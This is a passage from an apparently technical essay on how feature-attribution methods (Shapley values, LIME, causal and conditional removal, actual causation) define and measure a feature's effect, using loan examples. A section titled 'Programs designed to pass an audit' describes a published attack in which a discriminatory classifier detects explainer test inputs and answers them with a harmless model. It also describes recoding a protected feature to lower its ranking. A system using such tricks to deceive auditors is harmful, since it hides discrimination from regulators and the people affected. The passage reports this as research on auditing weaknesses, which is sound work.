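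Other researchers have combined the two models. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) adds connections among a network's input neurons so that the network can represent indirect effects during training. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) attaches a causal model of the features to the network and rewrites each feature in terms of the noise that produces it. An income of 30 implies average savings of 12, so this approach would attribute to the applicant's savings of 10 only the effect of the shortfall of 2.

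In a causal model that joins the program to the world, Janzing and colleagues intervene on the income entered into the program, while Heskes and colleagues intervene on the person's actual income, so neither result can refute the other.

### When the scores agree

The three value functions differ only in the distribution of the dropped features, which is P(X_R) for marginal removal, P(X_R | X_S = x_S) for conditional removal and P(X_R | do(X_S = x_S)) for the causal rule.

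If no feature affects another and no hidden cause connects them, the kept features neither influence the dropped ones nor carry information about them, so the three distributions are identical and so are the scores. Statistical independence in the data almost guarantees this. The exception is when effects cancel exactly, as when a hidden cause offsets the effect of income on savings so that the two look unrelated, even though a pay rise would still change savings.

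Suppose instead that income and savings are connected only through hidden causes. Observing a low income is then evidence about savings, so the conditional distribution shifts. But setting the income does not change savings, so the causal distribution is still P(X_R), and the causal scores equal the marginal ones.

If some features affect others, the causal scores also include indirect effects. For a linear program with two features, formulas from Heskes and colleagues let us see the difference directly. Let β₁ and β₂ be the program's weights on income and savings, and d₁ and d₂ the applicant's distances from the averages. Let a₁ be the change in expected savings per unit of income, and a₂ the change in expected income per unit of savings. Then

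score of income = β₁d₁ + T₁ − T₂
score of savings = β₂d₂ − T₁ + T₂

with T₁ = ½β₂a₁d₁ and T₂ = ½β₁a₂d₂. The term T₁ moves credit from savings to income, and T₂ moves credit the other way. Marginal removal drops both terms. Conditional removal keeps both. The causal rule keeps T₁ only if income affects savings, and T₂ only if savings affect income.

For the refused applicant, d₁ = −20 and d₂ = −10. If a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 1, then T₁ = −4 and T₂ = −2.5. Each pair below gives the score of income, then of savings:

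| Relation between income and savings | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated (a₁ = a₂ = 0) | −10, −10 | −10, −10 | −10, −10 |
| Hidden common cause only | −10, −10 | −11.5, −8.5 | −10, −10 |
| Income affects savings | −10, −10 | −11.5, −8.5 | −14, −6 |
| Each affects the other | −10, −10 | −11.5, −8.5 | −11.5, −8.5 |

Marginal and causal scores agree whenever the program uses no feature that another feature affects, even if there are arrows between features. For example, if the program ignored savings, β₂ would be 0 and T₁ would vanish. The scores can differ when the program uses a feature that another one affects, such as savings or debts that depend on earnings in a credit model.

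Heskes and colleagues prove that conditional scores also equal causal scores, which use do(), if a method adds causes before their effects and there are no hidden common causes. A low income then changes expected savings by the same amount whether we observe it or impose it.

### Whether the program-only model is too thin

Flaxman and colleagues object that the causal reading of marginal removal holds only for a "flat" graph, in which no feature affects another, and that the process behind real data is generally not flat. One could add that the program-only model leaves nothing to infer, since it has no confounding or unknown arrows and anyone with the code can compute every effect by running it. On this objection, calling the result causal gives it the prestige of causal inference, even though it involves none of the inference that makes that field difficult.

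But a claim that is easy to prove can still be causal. Randomised trials are valued because they make causal inference easy. Raskutti and colleagues list three conditions under which a feature with no statistical association with an outcome also has no causal effect on it. Chance must assign the feature's values, the observed outcome must be the one the assigned value produces, and every value of interest must have some chance of occurring. An auditor who fills the income field with random numbers meets all three by design, while a labour economist studying real incomes would have to argue for each.

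The thin model is also the right one for finding faults in code. Suppose a faulty data import records the applicant's income as 0. The savings entry is unaffected, so the score falls by 15 points. An engineer who used the model of real incomes would expect savings to fall by 12 as well and predict a drop of 27. Sarpong and Commey likewise call the marginal version "the natural quantity for debugging", assuming someone can set the features independently. Separate fields on a form usually satisfy that assumption.

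An audit can even find differences between programs that no record of real applicants would reveal. In an example adapted from Raskutti and colleagues, a bank receives each applicant's income from two sources that always agree. One program uses the average of the two entries and another uses only the second, so they give every real applicant the same score. Overwriting the first entry changes the output only of the program that uses the average, and the bank would want to know this before the first source breaks down.

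The objection does count against careless wording. "Your income lowered your score by 10 points" is correct about the entry on the form, but an applicant will read it as a statement about earnings and may conclude that earning 50 would raise their score only to 60. Flaxman and colleagues accept that SHAP can be faithful to its own predictive target. Their complaint is justified when someone uses the result to support a claim about people's circumstances, which a flat graph usually describes poorly even though it describes most forms accurately.

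### What a score of zero means

The distinction between program and world is easiest to lose when a feature scores zero, because "no effect" sounds unambiguous. Under the name null importance, Raskutti and colleagues give exact definitions to the senses of irrelevance that separated coat weight from job status:

| Null | Condition on feature j |
|---|---|
| Functional | f(x) stays the same whatever value xⱼ takes |
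| Marginal statistical | I(Xⱼ; Y) = 0 |
| Conditional statistical | I(Xⱼ; Y given all other features) = 0 |
| Risk-based | The lowest achievable error is the same without Xⱼ |
| Causal | P(Y after do(Xⱼ = x)) is the same for every x |

The functional null concerns the program alone, and the others concern the outcome Y. The functional and conditional nulls coincide if the features determine the outcome exactly, the other features do not determine feature j, and some technical conditions hold. In data about people, the features rarely determine the outcome exactly, since two applicants with identical forms may behave differently.

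A score of zero is weaker than any of these nulls. If the program ignores an entry, that entry's marginal Shapley value is zero for everyone, but a zero for one applicant doesn't show that the program ignores the entry. An applicant with exactly average income can get a marginal score of zero for income from a program that depends heavily on income.

A further complication with causal Shapley values appears if we vary only the program's weight on income. A negative weight could make sense, since a lender might think a high earner with modest savings spends too much.

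| Weight on income | Score change if the entry rises by 20 | Score change if real income rises by 20 | Marginal score of income | Causal score of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +10 | +18 | −10 | −14 |
| 0 | 0 | +8 | 0 | −4 |
| −0.2 | −4 | +4 | +4 | 0 |
| −0.4 | −8 | 0 | +8 | +4 |

With a weight of −0.2, the causal score is zero although both kinds of change affect the output. When income comes first in the Shapley order, the applicant's low income reduces expected savings and lowers v by 4. When income comes after savings, only the negative weight has an effect, and v rises by 4, so the average is zero. Raskutti and colleagues know of no evidence on how often this cancellation happens in practice.

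The last row contradicts their guarantee as they state it, that a feature's causal Shapley value is zero if setting the feature never changes the expected output. With a weight of −0.4, a pay rise has no effect on the expected score, because the gain through savings exactly offsets the loss through the weight, yet the causal score is +4. Their proof relies on a stronger condition, that setting the feature makes no difference even after setting any combination of the others. A causal Shapley value of zero is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a total effect of zero.

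That guarantee is also about f, the program's output, while their general definition of the causal null is about the outcome Y. We could conclude nothing about repayment from a zero causal Shapley value, even if cancellation never occurred.

Legal and ethical standards differ along the same lines. Raskutti and colleagues describe several definitions of fairness as requiring a protected attribute, such as gender, to satisfy a particular null. They read individual fairness as requiring that the prediction not respond to small changes in the attribute, which is a local form of the functional null. Counterfactual fairness requires that intervening on the attribute leave the distribution of predictions unchanged, and demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of the attribute. A lending program that does not take gender as an input automatically meets the functional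 standard. If gender affects pay and the program uses pay, it can still fail counterfactual fairness, and a marginal score of zero for gender would not reveal the failure.

### Scoring actions by their effect on the outcome

A bank or a government that wants more people to repay needs effects on repayment, and the score is at best a proxy for them. Georgiades and Varnava (2026), in *CAS*, propose a Causal Attribution Score for this purpose. Most attribution methods divide up f(x) minus a baseline prediction. Theirs divides up

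E[Y(a₁) − Y(a₀) | X = x]

where Y(a₀) is the outcome for a person if nobody acts, and Y(a₁) is the outcome if someone carries out a stated list of actions. The analyst must therefore name the actions before computing anything. For a set S of actions, v(S) is the expected outcome when someone carries out only those actions. The ordinary Shapley formula then gives each action j a contribution φⱼ, and its local score is its share of the total:

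|φⱼ| / Σ|φₖ|

Suppose the refused applicant could raise their income to 50, their savings to 20, or both. Raising income alone increases the chance of repayment by 12 points, and raising savings alone increases it by 10. Doing both adds only 14, because savings end up at 20 whether or not income rises, so raising income adds only its direct effect of 4. The Shapley contributions are 8 for income and 6 for savings, which gives scores of 57% for income and 43% for savings. By comparison, income's share of the applicant's shortfall from the average score is 50% under marginal removal and 70% under the causal rule.

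The shares leave out the size and direction of the effects. Two actions that together add 0.14 points could have the same shares as two that add 14. Georgiades and Varnava also define a signed version, and they advise keeping the raw effects when someone has to choose an action. They offer two summaries for a whole population, the average of each action's share across people and its share of everyone's effects added together. An action with a large effect on only a few people can rank low by the average but high by the share of the total.

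This method needs much stronger assumptions than an audit does. No hidden factor may affect both who receives an action and their outcome, every kind of person must have some chance of receiving each combination of actions, and the analyst must specify whether one person's treatment affects others. If the bank estimated the effect of a pay rise from its own records, the unrecorded relatives would violate the first assumption, and the estimate would be 18 points instead of 12.

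Georgiades and Varnava tested the score on simulated data with three actions and known effects, in eight runs of 2,200 people each. Its average error in an action's share was 0.107, compared with 0.173 for a simpler method that measures each action separately. This advantage disappeared when the actions did not interact, as the theory predicts. Even with interactions, the practical gain was small. The score identified the most important action for 80% of people, and the simpler method did so for 78%.

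Their real-data studies use a variant called Feature-CAS, which scores people's characteristics instead of actions. They first estimate how much a treatment changed each person's outcome, train a model to predict that effect, and explain the model with TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for decision trees. The attribution method is an ordinary one, and the scores are causal only because the model predicts a causal effect. In data on eligibility for a US workplace pension plan, having an individual retirement account was the second most important feature for predicting a person's financial assets, but only the seventh for predicting how much eligibility changed those assets. In a Pennsylvania experiment that offered unemployed people a bonus for finding work, having exactly one dependent ranked thirteenth for predicting the outcome but second for predicting the bonus's effect.

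The two rankings measure different things, so these shifts do not mean that SHAP ranked the features wrongly. They also do not mean that acquiring a dependent would change anyone's unemployment, a reading Georgiades and Varnava explicitly exclude. The individual explanations are also unstable. For one typical person in the Pennsylvania data, the estimated effect of the bonus on the logarithm of unemployment duration was −0.07 in the main analysis but averaged −0.15 over five reruns, with a standard deviation of 0.12. Their explanation adds up exactly to the estimated effect, but the estimate itself is still this uncertain.

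## Whether removing a feature is a well-defined intervention

The effects in the lending example compared two settings, such as income entries of 30 and 50. A removal score specifies only one setting. The expression do(X = x) needs a value for x, and "removed" is not a possible income entry. Covert and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to withhold some features while keeping the rest. In practice, every method puts something in the feature's place, and whether the method performs an intervention depends on the substitute.

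### What takes the feature's place

Take the bank's first program, which returns 0.9 for adequate savings and 0.3 for low savings. A method keeps the refused applicant's missing job and removes their low savings:

| How the method removes the savings | Score | Kind of operation |
|---|---|---|
| Enters "adequate" | 0.90 | One intervention |
| Enters "low" | 0.30 | One intervention, which changes nothing here |
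| Draws an entry from all applicants | 0.60 | A randomised intervention |
| Draws any entry except the applicant's own | 0.90 | A randomised intervention that depends on the removed value |
| Averages over applicants without a job | 0.42 | An observation |
| Trains a new model on job status alone | 0.42 | A change of model |

(The last row assumes that the program's scores equal the true repayment rates.)

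Drawing a dropped feature's replacement value at random from all applicants is an intervention in the same sense as a randomised trial, and the result is an average over many values. The definition of the intervention includes the probability of drawing each value. Some methods draw every possible value equally often, and others draw each dropped feature from a different applicant, which breaks up combinations that usually occur together.

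The fourth row is the rule LIME uses for yes/no and other categorical features in tabular data. LIME explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the program's outputs for many altered copies of the input. The rule never draws the original value as a replacement, so a yes/no feature always flips to its opposite. Covert and colleagues do not count this as full removal, because the replacement still depends on the value the method was supposed to withhold.

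Conditional removal does not set savings to any value. Its main justification, consistency with the laws of probability, does not involve an intervention either.

Retraining changes the program itself. A new model without access to savings would use job status as a stand-in, which the bank's program never does. The figure of 0.42 therefore measures how well someone could predict without the savings, not how the existing program treats them.

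Blurring is a perfectly definite intervention on the fine detail of an image, but it doesn't remove the large shapes.

Some models do have an input value that means "missing". If the bank's program learned from forms on which some people left the savings field blank, an auditor can set the field to blank and run the program. Some explanation methods create this option by hiding features at random during training, so that the model learns to treat a zero as a missing value. But a blank on a real form may itself be informative. If people with low savings tend to skip the question, the program will have learned to treat a blank as a bad sign, and the auditor will measure the effect of skipping the question instead of the effect of not knowing the answer.

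### Black pixels on a black background

A feature that already equals its fixed replacement always scores zero, however much the model relies on it. Covert and colleagues encountered this problem with MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits on a black background, where black has the value zero. A four differs from a nine partly because the top of a four is open. But if a method removes pixels by setting them to zero, removing the black pixels in that gap does not change the image, so they all score zero, whether the method removes pixels one at a time or averages over all subsets.

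If the replacement were white, the pixels in the gap could receive large scores, and the fully white pixels in the pen strokes would score zero. Both results are calculated correctly, because each score compares a pixel's actual value with one fixed alternative, and replacing black with black changes nothing. A researcher who wants to know whether the gap matters has to decide what might have filled it.

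### Inputs that never occur

Marginal removal avoids choosing a single alternative by drawing replacement values from the data, but it combines values from different cases. In their work on asymmetric values, Frye and colleagues note that with census data it can produce a husband who has never married. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, describe a model that uses both gender and pregnancy. A test that shuffles pregnancy among the cases requires predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. The training data contain no pregnant men, so these predictions depend on how the learning method happens to extrapolate.

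To find out how much this matters, Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that is a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features have a weight of 1 and the ninth has a weight of 1.2, so the correct ranking is known. When the features were independent, permutation tests recovered this ranking for random forests, neural networks and linear models. When the first two features had a correlation of 0.9, the tests on forests and networks ranked them above the other three features with the same weight, and often above the ninth. The tests on linear models still gave the correct ranking.

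A smaller simulation shows the cause. The outcome equals x₁ plus noise and does not depend on x₂, but the two features are highly correlated. Where there are data, the forest learns that only x₁ matters. There are no data in the corners where one feature is high and the other low, so each tree extends its prediction from a neighbouring region, and either feature can determine which region. The forest's output therefore varies with x₂ in those corners, and shuffling x₂ moves many test cases into them.

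The forest's output does change when someone overwrites x₂ with a distant value, so the test is accurate about the forest in that sense. The mistake is to read the score as the importance of x₂ for the outcome, or for the predictions the forest makes in ordinary use. Hooker and Mentch stress that correlated features cause the problem only if the model is also flexible enough to make odd predictions where it has no data, although they add that this combination is very common.

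They recommend retraining the model without the feature, or replacing the feature's values with new ones drawn to be consistent with the other features. In their simulation, both methods agreed on the ranking, but they also lowered the scores of the two correlated features, because each could substitute for the other. On hourly bike-rental data, temperature ranked high in the usual permutation test and low after retraining. The low rank shows only that other features can replace temperature, and does not mean that the original model did not use it.

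Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) extend the objection to SHAP and propose three remedies in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. One remedy rescales every feature to a normal distribution, predicts one feature from the others, and shuffles only the part of it that the prediction misses. They prove that the new cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if the rescaled features are jointly normal. In that case, the method draws the feature from its distribution given the others, so it is a form of conditional removal.

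Another of their remedies, which builds on accumulated local effects plots, is still an intervention. These plots divide a feature's range into narrow intervals. For each real case, the method moves the feature to the two ends of its interval, leaves the other features alone, and records the difference in output. Like marginal removal, it sets the feature's value directly, but it uses only nearby values, so the altered cases stay close to real ones. Hooker and Mentch warn that local methods in general can miss large effects because their steps are small. If a model switches its answer at a threshold far from any observed case, such a method will find almost no effect.

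### Programs designed to pass an audit

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, turned extrapolation into an attack. They imagined a company that wants to deploy a discriminatory classifier f and knows that a regulator will inspect it with LIME or SHAP. The company also trains a detector that recognises the artificial inputs these tools create, and wraps everything in a new program:

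e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case
e(x) = ψ(x) otherwise

where ψ is a harmless classifier. Real people get the discriminatory decision, and the regulator's test cases mostly get the harmless one.

For the datasets on 6,172 criminal defendants and 1,994 US communities, f's predictions depended only on race, and ψ used an invented feature unrelated to race. For the dataset on 1,000 German loan applicants, f used gender, and ψ used loan payments relative to income.

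| Dataset | LIME fooled | SHAP fooled | Agreement with f on real cases (SHAP attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Loan applicants | 91% | 85% | 80% |

"Fooled" means that the explanation no longer ranked race or gender as the most important feature. In the attack on LIME, the wrapped program agreed with f on every real case. The attack on SHAP was weaker than it looks from the middle column. In the communities data, the wrapped program decided a quarter of real cases differently from f, so the attack disguised f partly by changing its decisions. When ψ used two invented features instead of one, the attack on SHAP succeeded for only 67% of defendants and 71% of communities.

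Marginal removal can rank a feature first even if it never affects a real decision. Suppose a program receives a person's race (coded 0 or 1), another entry that always matches it, and the result of a coin flip. The program returns race if the first two entries match, and the coin otherwise. They match for every real person, so the program always returns race and never uses the coin. For a person whose entries are all 1, marginal Shapley values give race 0.21, the matching entry 0.21 and the coin 0.08. Now suppose that nine entries always match race instead of one, and that the program returns the coin if any of them differs from race. The coin then has the highest value, 0.20, and race has only 0.03.

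These scores are still correct averages of what the program does when someone overwrites its entries. The attack succeeds because the auditor wants to know about decisions on real people, but most of the experiments involve people who could not exist. Conditional removal gives the coin a score of zero in both versions, but it doesn't single out race either. It divides the credit equally among race and the entries that match it, giving each 0.25 in the first version and 0.05 in the second.

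### Keeping to realistic inputs

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, use such cases to argue for conditional removal. The "data manifold" is the region where realistic inputs lie. They trained a neural network to predict from census data whether people earn more than $50,000, then adjusted it to penalize dependence on sex. The adjusted network's predictions agreed with the original's on 98.5% of the data. Marginal removal gave sex a score of zero in the adjusted network, whereas conditional removal gave similar explanations for both networks.

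Frye and colleagues regard the zero as a failure, because a bias in the original predictions would survive in the adjusted ones. But the case differs from the attack by Slack and colleagues, in which the wrapped program still uses race when it decides about real people. The adjusted network has largely stopped using the entry for sex and relies on other features that carry the same information. The zero is correct about the entry but doesn't rule out bias in the predictions, as with a lending program that uses pay but not gender.

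Frye and colleagues' test on outliers is harder to dispute because its target follows from how the outliers were made, whereas other tests take one removal rule's scores as the target. They simulated data in which 20 features normally agree, apart from noise, but in 1% of cases the first five disagree with the rest. A detector identified these outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should give its five highest scores to the five features that break the pattern. With marginal removal, a quarter of the explanations failed this test at minimal noise and two-thirds failed at the highest noise level. Conditional removal made far fewer errors. Marginal removal fails more often because it mixes features from different cases, and mixing even two ordinary cases can break the pattern and create a new outlier.

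Frye and colleagues also compared conditional removal with retraining. They trained a random forest to predict LSD use from the use of ten other drugs, and a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of those drugs. The Shapley values from the separate forests matched the conditional scores of the original forest. This supports the view that conditional removal measures how informative the features are, since we cannot learn how the original forest works from 1,024 other models.

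Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, look for a compromise. They accept that an explanation should set features by intervention, but they discard the results that fall outside a region Z of realistic inputs:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z]

Changes to the model outside Z do not affect their method, ManifoldShap, and they report that it is much less sensitive to correlations than conditional removal is. But when features depend strongly on one another, it can still give credit to a feature the model does not use. For the program that returns the first of two features that are always equal, the only realistic inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1). Setting the second feature to 1 makes the restriction discard every case in which the first is 0, so v rises from 0.5 to 1. The unused second feature then scores 0.25, the same result that led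 Janzing and colleagues to reject conditional removal.

The scores also depend on where the user draws the boundary of Z. In the first loan example, 10% of applicants have adequate savings but no job, and another 10% have a job but low savings. If Z includes both groups, ManifoldShap gives a score of 0 to the refused applicant's lack of a job and −0.30 to their low savings, as marginal removal does. If Z excludes them, each feature scores −0.15. These groups make up a fifth of applicants, so they are clearly realistic, but with dozens of continuous features there is no obvious place for the boundary.

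Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove that each rule buys one kind of stability at the expense of another. Suppose two models give nearly the same output for every realistic input. Their conditional scores must then be close, but their marginal and fixed-value scores need not be, because those also depend on how the models treat unrealistic inputs. The order reverses when the model stays the same and the input changes slightly. If L is the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input, then v(S) can change at the following rates:

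| Removal rule | Maximum change in v(S) per unit of change in the input |
|---|---|
| Fixed value | L |
| Marginal | L |
| Conditional | L + 2BM |

B is the largest output the model can give, and M measures how quickly the distribution of the dropped features changes as the kept features change. M is zero for independent features and can be very large when one feature nearly determines another. Two almost identical applicants may therefore get quite different conditional explanations, even from a smooth model. These are upper limits and assume exact calculation. In practice, errors in estimating the distributions also affect conditional removal.

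Restricting removal to realistic inputs also doesn't settle what counts as a single feature. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes a vendor who recodes a protected feature, for instance by regrouping the categories of race, to lower its SHAP ranking before an audit. The vendor doesn't need to detect artificial inputs, because the recoding changes what the auditor removes.

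Unrealistic inputs are still useful for some purposes. A bank that wants to know what will happen if one of two matching data feeds breaks down has to test inputs where the feeds disagree, even though they never have before. The objection applies when someone uses such a test to explain decisions about ordinary applicants.

### When either of two causes is enough

Removing one feature at a time can miss a cause, as Datta and colleagues found, even when the replacement value is clear and removal creates no impossible inputs. Suppose a program returns 1 if either x₁ or x₂ is 1, and both are 1. If removing a feature means setting it to 0, removing either one alone leaves the output at 1, so each feature scores zero. Removing both would change the output to 0.

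Shapley values avoid this result. Whichever feature comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5. But they would also get 0.5 each if the program required both features to equal 1, because then the second to arrive would make all the difference:

| | x₁ OR x₂ | x₁ AND x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Change from removing one feature | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each | 0.5 | 0.5 |
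| Responsibility of each | 1/2 | 1 |
| Smallest sets that are sufficient alone | {x₁} and {x₂} | {x₁, x₂} |

An applicant who wants to know whether losing one qualification would have made the lender deny the loan needs the first row, which the Shapley values don't show.

The last two rows come from research on actual causation, which asks what caused a particular event. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) uses Joseph Halpern's 2015 definition, which revises his earlier work with Pearl. Under this definition, a set of facts caused an outcome if (1) the facts and the outcome actually occurred, (2) changing those facts would have changed the outcome, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values, and (3) no smaller set of those facts meets the first two conditions. In the OR case, x₁ = 1 alone fails the second condition, because x₂ is actually 1 and keeps the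 output at 1. The two facts together are the cause, and each is part of it.

The earlier definition lets the analyst change other variables as well. *Explanations for Occluded Images* (Chockler et al., 2021) adapts it to images. A pixel is a cause of a classification if masking some set of other pixels leaves the classification unchanged, but masking that pixel as well changes it. The pixel's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the size of the smallest such set. In the OR case, x₁ makes a difference only after x₂ is set to 0, so k is 1 and the responsibility of x₁ is 1/2. In the AND case, k is 0, so its responsibility is 1.

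A feature's responsibility measures how close it came to being decisive, and responsibilities need not sum to a fixed total, unlike Shapley values, which divide one among the features. Suppose a program approves applications that meet at least three of five criteria, and an applicant meets all five. Two criteria would have to fail before any of the other three became decisive, so each criterion has a responsibility of 1/3, for a total of 5/3, while each Shapley value is 1/5.

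### A variable for being masked

Research on actual causation offers a formal solution to the problem that "removed" is not a value a feature can take. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) represents each pixel in the causal model by a switch rather than by its colour. A pixel is visible when its switch is 1 and masked when its switch is 0, so removing it is an ordinary do() intervention that sets the switch to 0. The output variable records whether the classification stays the same. An explanation is a smallest set of visible pixels that preserves the classification when all the others are masked.

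With this solution, someone still has to choose what a masked pixel looks like. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) uses ReX, an image explainer that works this way, with a default masking value of 0. ReX applies this value after the software has processed the image, so a masked pixel isn't necessarily black. The pixels that ReX identifies as sufficient are sufficient against that background, and another background could require a different set. Masked images are also unrealistic inputs, since few photographs consist of a small visible patch on a uniform background.

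Chockler and colleagues assume that pixels are independent of one another, which makes their definition equivalent to the general definition of actual cause. Chockler and Halpern accept in *Explaining Image Classifiers* (2024) that "there may well be some causal connection between pixels in an image". The assumption is safe for an image file, as Chattopadhyay and colleagues argued, but it is doubtful for the scene in the photograph, where removing a cat's head would also remove the head's shadow.

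### Parts that compensate for one another

Switching off one component inside a neural network can change what later components do, whereas overwriting one entry on a form leaves the other entries unchanged. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) switched off single attention layers, which move information between words in the text, in a language model. They found that another layer often compensated for the loss, so the measured effect on the output was smaller than the normal contribution of the layer they had switched off.

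Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same tendency in models of several families and sizes when they switched off individual attention heads, the parts of an attention layer. The repair was incomplete and varied greatly from one text to another, occasionally overshooting the original effect. Compensation is therefore a common source of error in removal experiments, but researchers can't assume that a component with no measured effect has a full backup.

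Suppose a main component outputs 1, and a backup outputs 1 only when the main one is off. This differs from the OR program, where both causes are active from the start. Switching off the main component has no effect on the result. But if a researcher holds the backup at its actual value of 0 while switching off the main component, the result drops to 0. Halpern's definition allows this step, so it counts the main component as a cause. In mediation terms, the main component's direct effect is 1 and its total effect is 0, because the backup's response cancels the direct effect.

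### Deletion tests

Since different removal rules so often give different explanations, researchers would like to test explanations against the model itself. A common method, the deletion test, removes the highest-ranked features first and measures how much the model's performance drops. But this test also requires choosing a removal rule.

Covert and colleagues showed how much this matters, using 100 MNIST digits. They compared Shapley explanations based on several removal rules, including one that uses a surrogate, a second model that learns to reproduce the original model's predictions when some pixels are hidden. A surrogate approximates conditional removal. They then ran the deletion test three times, with a different way of removing pixels each time. The scores below measure the model's error as pixels disappear, so higher is better:

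| Rule behind the explanation | Test replaces pixels with zeros | Test uses the surrogate | Test uses a model trained with hidden pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 10.286 | 0.466 | 0.690 |
| Marginal | 6.797 | 1.451 | 1.781 |
| Surrogate | 4.443 | 3.151 | 3.728 |

The explanation based on zeros scores more than twice as high as the one based on the surrogate when the test also uses zeros, but the surrogate explanation scores almost seven times as high when the test uses the surrogate. This is partly because some informative pixels are already black. For example, painting the gap at the top of a four black doesn't change the image, so an explanation that correctly ranks the gap as informative doesn't score any higher for it when the test uses zeros.

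The third test looks more neutral because it uses a model that played no part in any of the explanations, but the surrogate explanation still ranks first. Covert and colleagues say this is because a model trained with hidden pixels also approximates conditional removal. They conclude that the third test measures how much information the highly ranked pixels contain, not how faithfully an explanation describes the original model.

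## Whether the causal model can be known, and what happens when it is wrong

Anyone who can run the bank's program and has a table of past applicants can compute marginal or conditional scores. Causal Shapley values also require a feature graph, and the table alone rarely determines one.

### Different graphs that fit the same data

In the first loan example, the same table of applicants could arise because jobs help people save, because savings help people find work, or because a hidden factor, such as well-off relatives, causes both. Collecting data on more applicants would not show which explanation is right, because all three would still produce the same pattern.

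With three or more features, the data can rule out some graphs. If age affects income and income affects savings, with no other links, then age and savings are unrelated among people with the same income. If age and savings both affected income instead, they would be unrelated in the whole population but usually related among people with the same income. Search algorithms use such patterns to narrow down the possible graphs. But the first pattern would also appear if savings affected income and income affected age. We reject that graph because we know from outside the data that income can't affect age.

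Further assumptions can settle more of the arrows, as the assumption of non-Gaussian noise did for Martin and Haufe's random linear models.

### Identifiability

Even the correct graph may not be enough to determine a causal quantity from observed data. The quantity is identifiable from a graph if all SCMs that have this graph and produce the same observed data give it the same value.

*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* gives an example of two causal models that fit the same data but give different results when someone intervenes on X. Let U and E be independent random numbers with mean 0, and let X copy U. In one model, Y = X − U + E, and in the other, Y = E. Since X always equals U, the two models produce identical data. But if someone sets X to 2, U does not change, so the average of Y rises to 2 in the first model and remains 0 in the second. Both models fit a graph in which X affects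 Y and a hidden variable affects both.

The refused applicant who earns 30 thousand and has savings of 10 thousand could be in the same situation. Suppose we know that income affects savings and that well-off relatives affect both. In the data, savings rise by 0.4 thousand for each extra thousand of income, but we don't know how much of this is the effect of income itself. If that effect is a, the causal Shapley values are

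score of income = −10 − 10a
score of savings = −10 + 10a

The scores are −14 and −6 if a is 0.4, −12 and −8 if a is 0.2, and −16 and −4 if a is 0.6 and the relatives' influence partly hides it. All three cases fit the same table. To choose between them, the bank would need an experiment, a record of the relatives, or another assumption.

### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

Researchers sort questions about an SCM into three layers. The first concerns observations, such as how many low earners have savings. The second concerns interventions, such as what would happen to savings if someone raised people's incomes. The third concerns counterfactuals, such as whether this applicant would have got the loan with a higher income.

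The Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues published in 2022, shows that data from a lower layer almost never settle all the questions in a higher one. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a formal version. The second layer "collapses" to the first for a particular SCM if every SCM that matches its observations also matches it under all interventions, and the SCMs for which this happens have measure zero. The chance of drawing one at random is zero, like the chance of drawing exactly 0.5 from all the numbers between 0 and 1.

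A more flexible learning method does not solve this problem. According to *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021), for almost any true SCM, a neural version can match the observational data exactly but behave differently under intervention. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) describes SCMs as "almost never identifiable from data".

The theorem guarantees that some interventional question can't be answered from observations alone, but the one we care about may still be answerable. *The Causal-Neural Connection* explains that imposing the true causal graph can also make the answers agree under some conditions. The theorem does not limit what an auditor can learn about the bank's program, because the auditor can set its inputs and run it. For causal Shapley values of the program's output, the only unknown is how the dropped features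 respond when someone sets the others.

### A partial order instead of a full graph

The partial order that Heskes and colleagues ask for instead of a full graph defines a chain graph, in which arrows run between groups and undirected lines connect the features within a group. Once the user has chosen between a hidden common cause and mutual influence for each group, the distribution of the dropped features is

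P(X_R | do(X_S = x_S)) = Π P(dropped members | earlier groups) × Π P(dropped members | earlier groups, kept members)

The first product runs over the groups whose features share a hidden cause, and the second runs over the groups whose features influence each other. A feature in an earlier group has its set value if the method keeps it and a randomly drawn value if the method drops it.

In the bike-rental model, temperature and humidity are in the same group, which comes after the season in the causal order. Suppose the method keeps a high humidity and removes the temperature. If the two features are assumed to influence each other, the method draws a temperature that fits both the season and the humidity, but if they are assumed to share a hidden common cause, it draws one that fits only the season, because setting the humidity would not change the temperature.

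The right-hand side of the formula contains no do(), so ordinary records are enough to estimate it. The price is an assumption that no hidden cause connects features in different groups. A user therefore cannot describe the case in which income affects savings and relatives affect both. If the true value of a is 0.2, the correct scores are −12 and −8, but none of the available settings produces them:

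| Setting | Score of income | Score of savings |
|---|---|---|
| Income before savings | −14 | −6 |
| One group, hidden common cause | −10 | −10 |
| One group, mutual influence | −11.5 | −8.5 |

Users of the shapr package who don't specify a causal model are still choosing one. Olsen explains that the software computes conditional Shapley values by default, which is the special case in which all the features influence one another.

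### Estimating do-Shapley values from records

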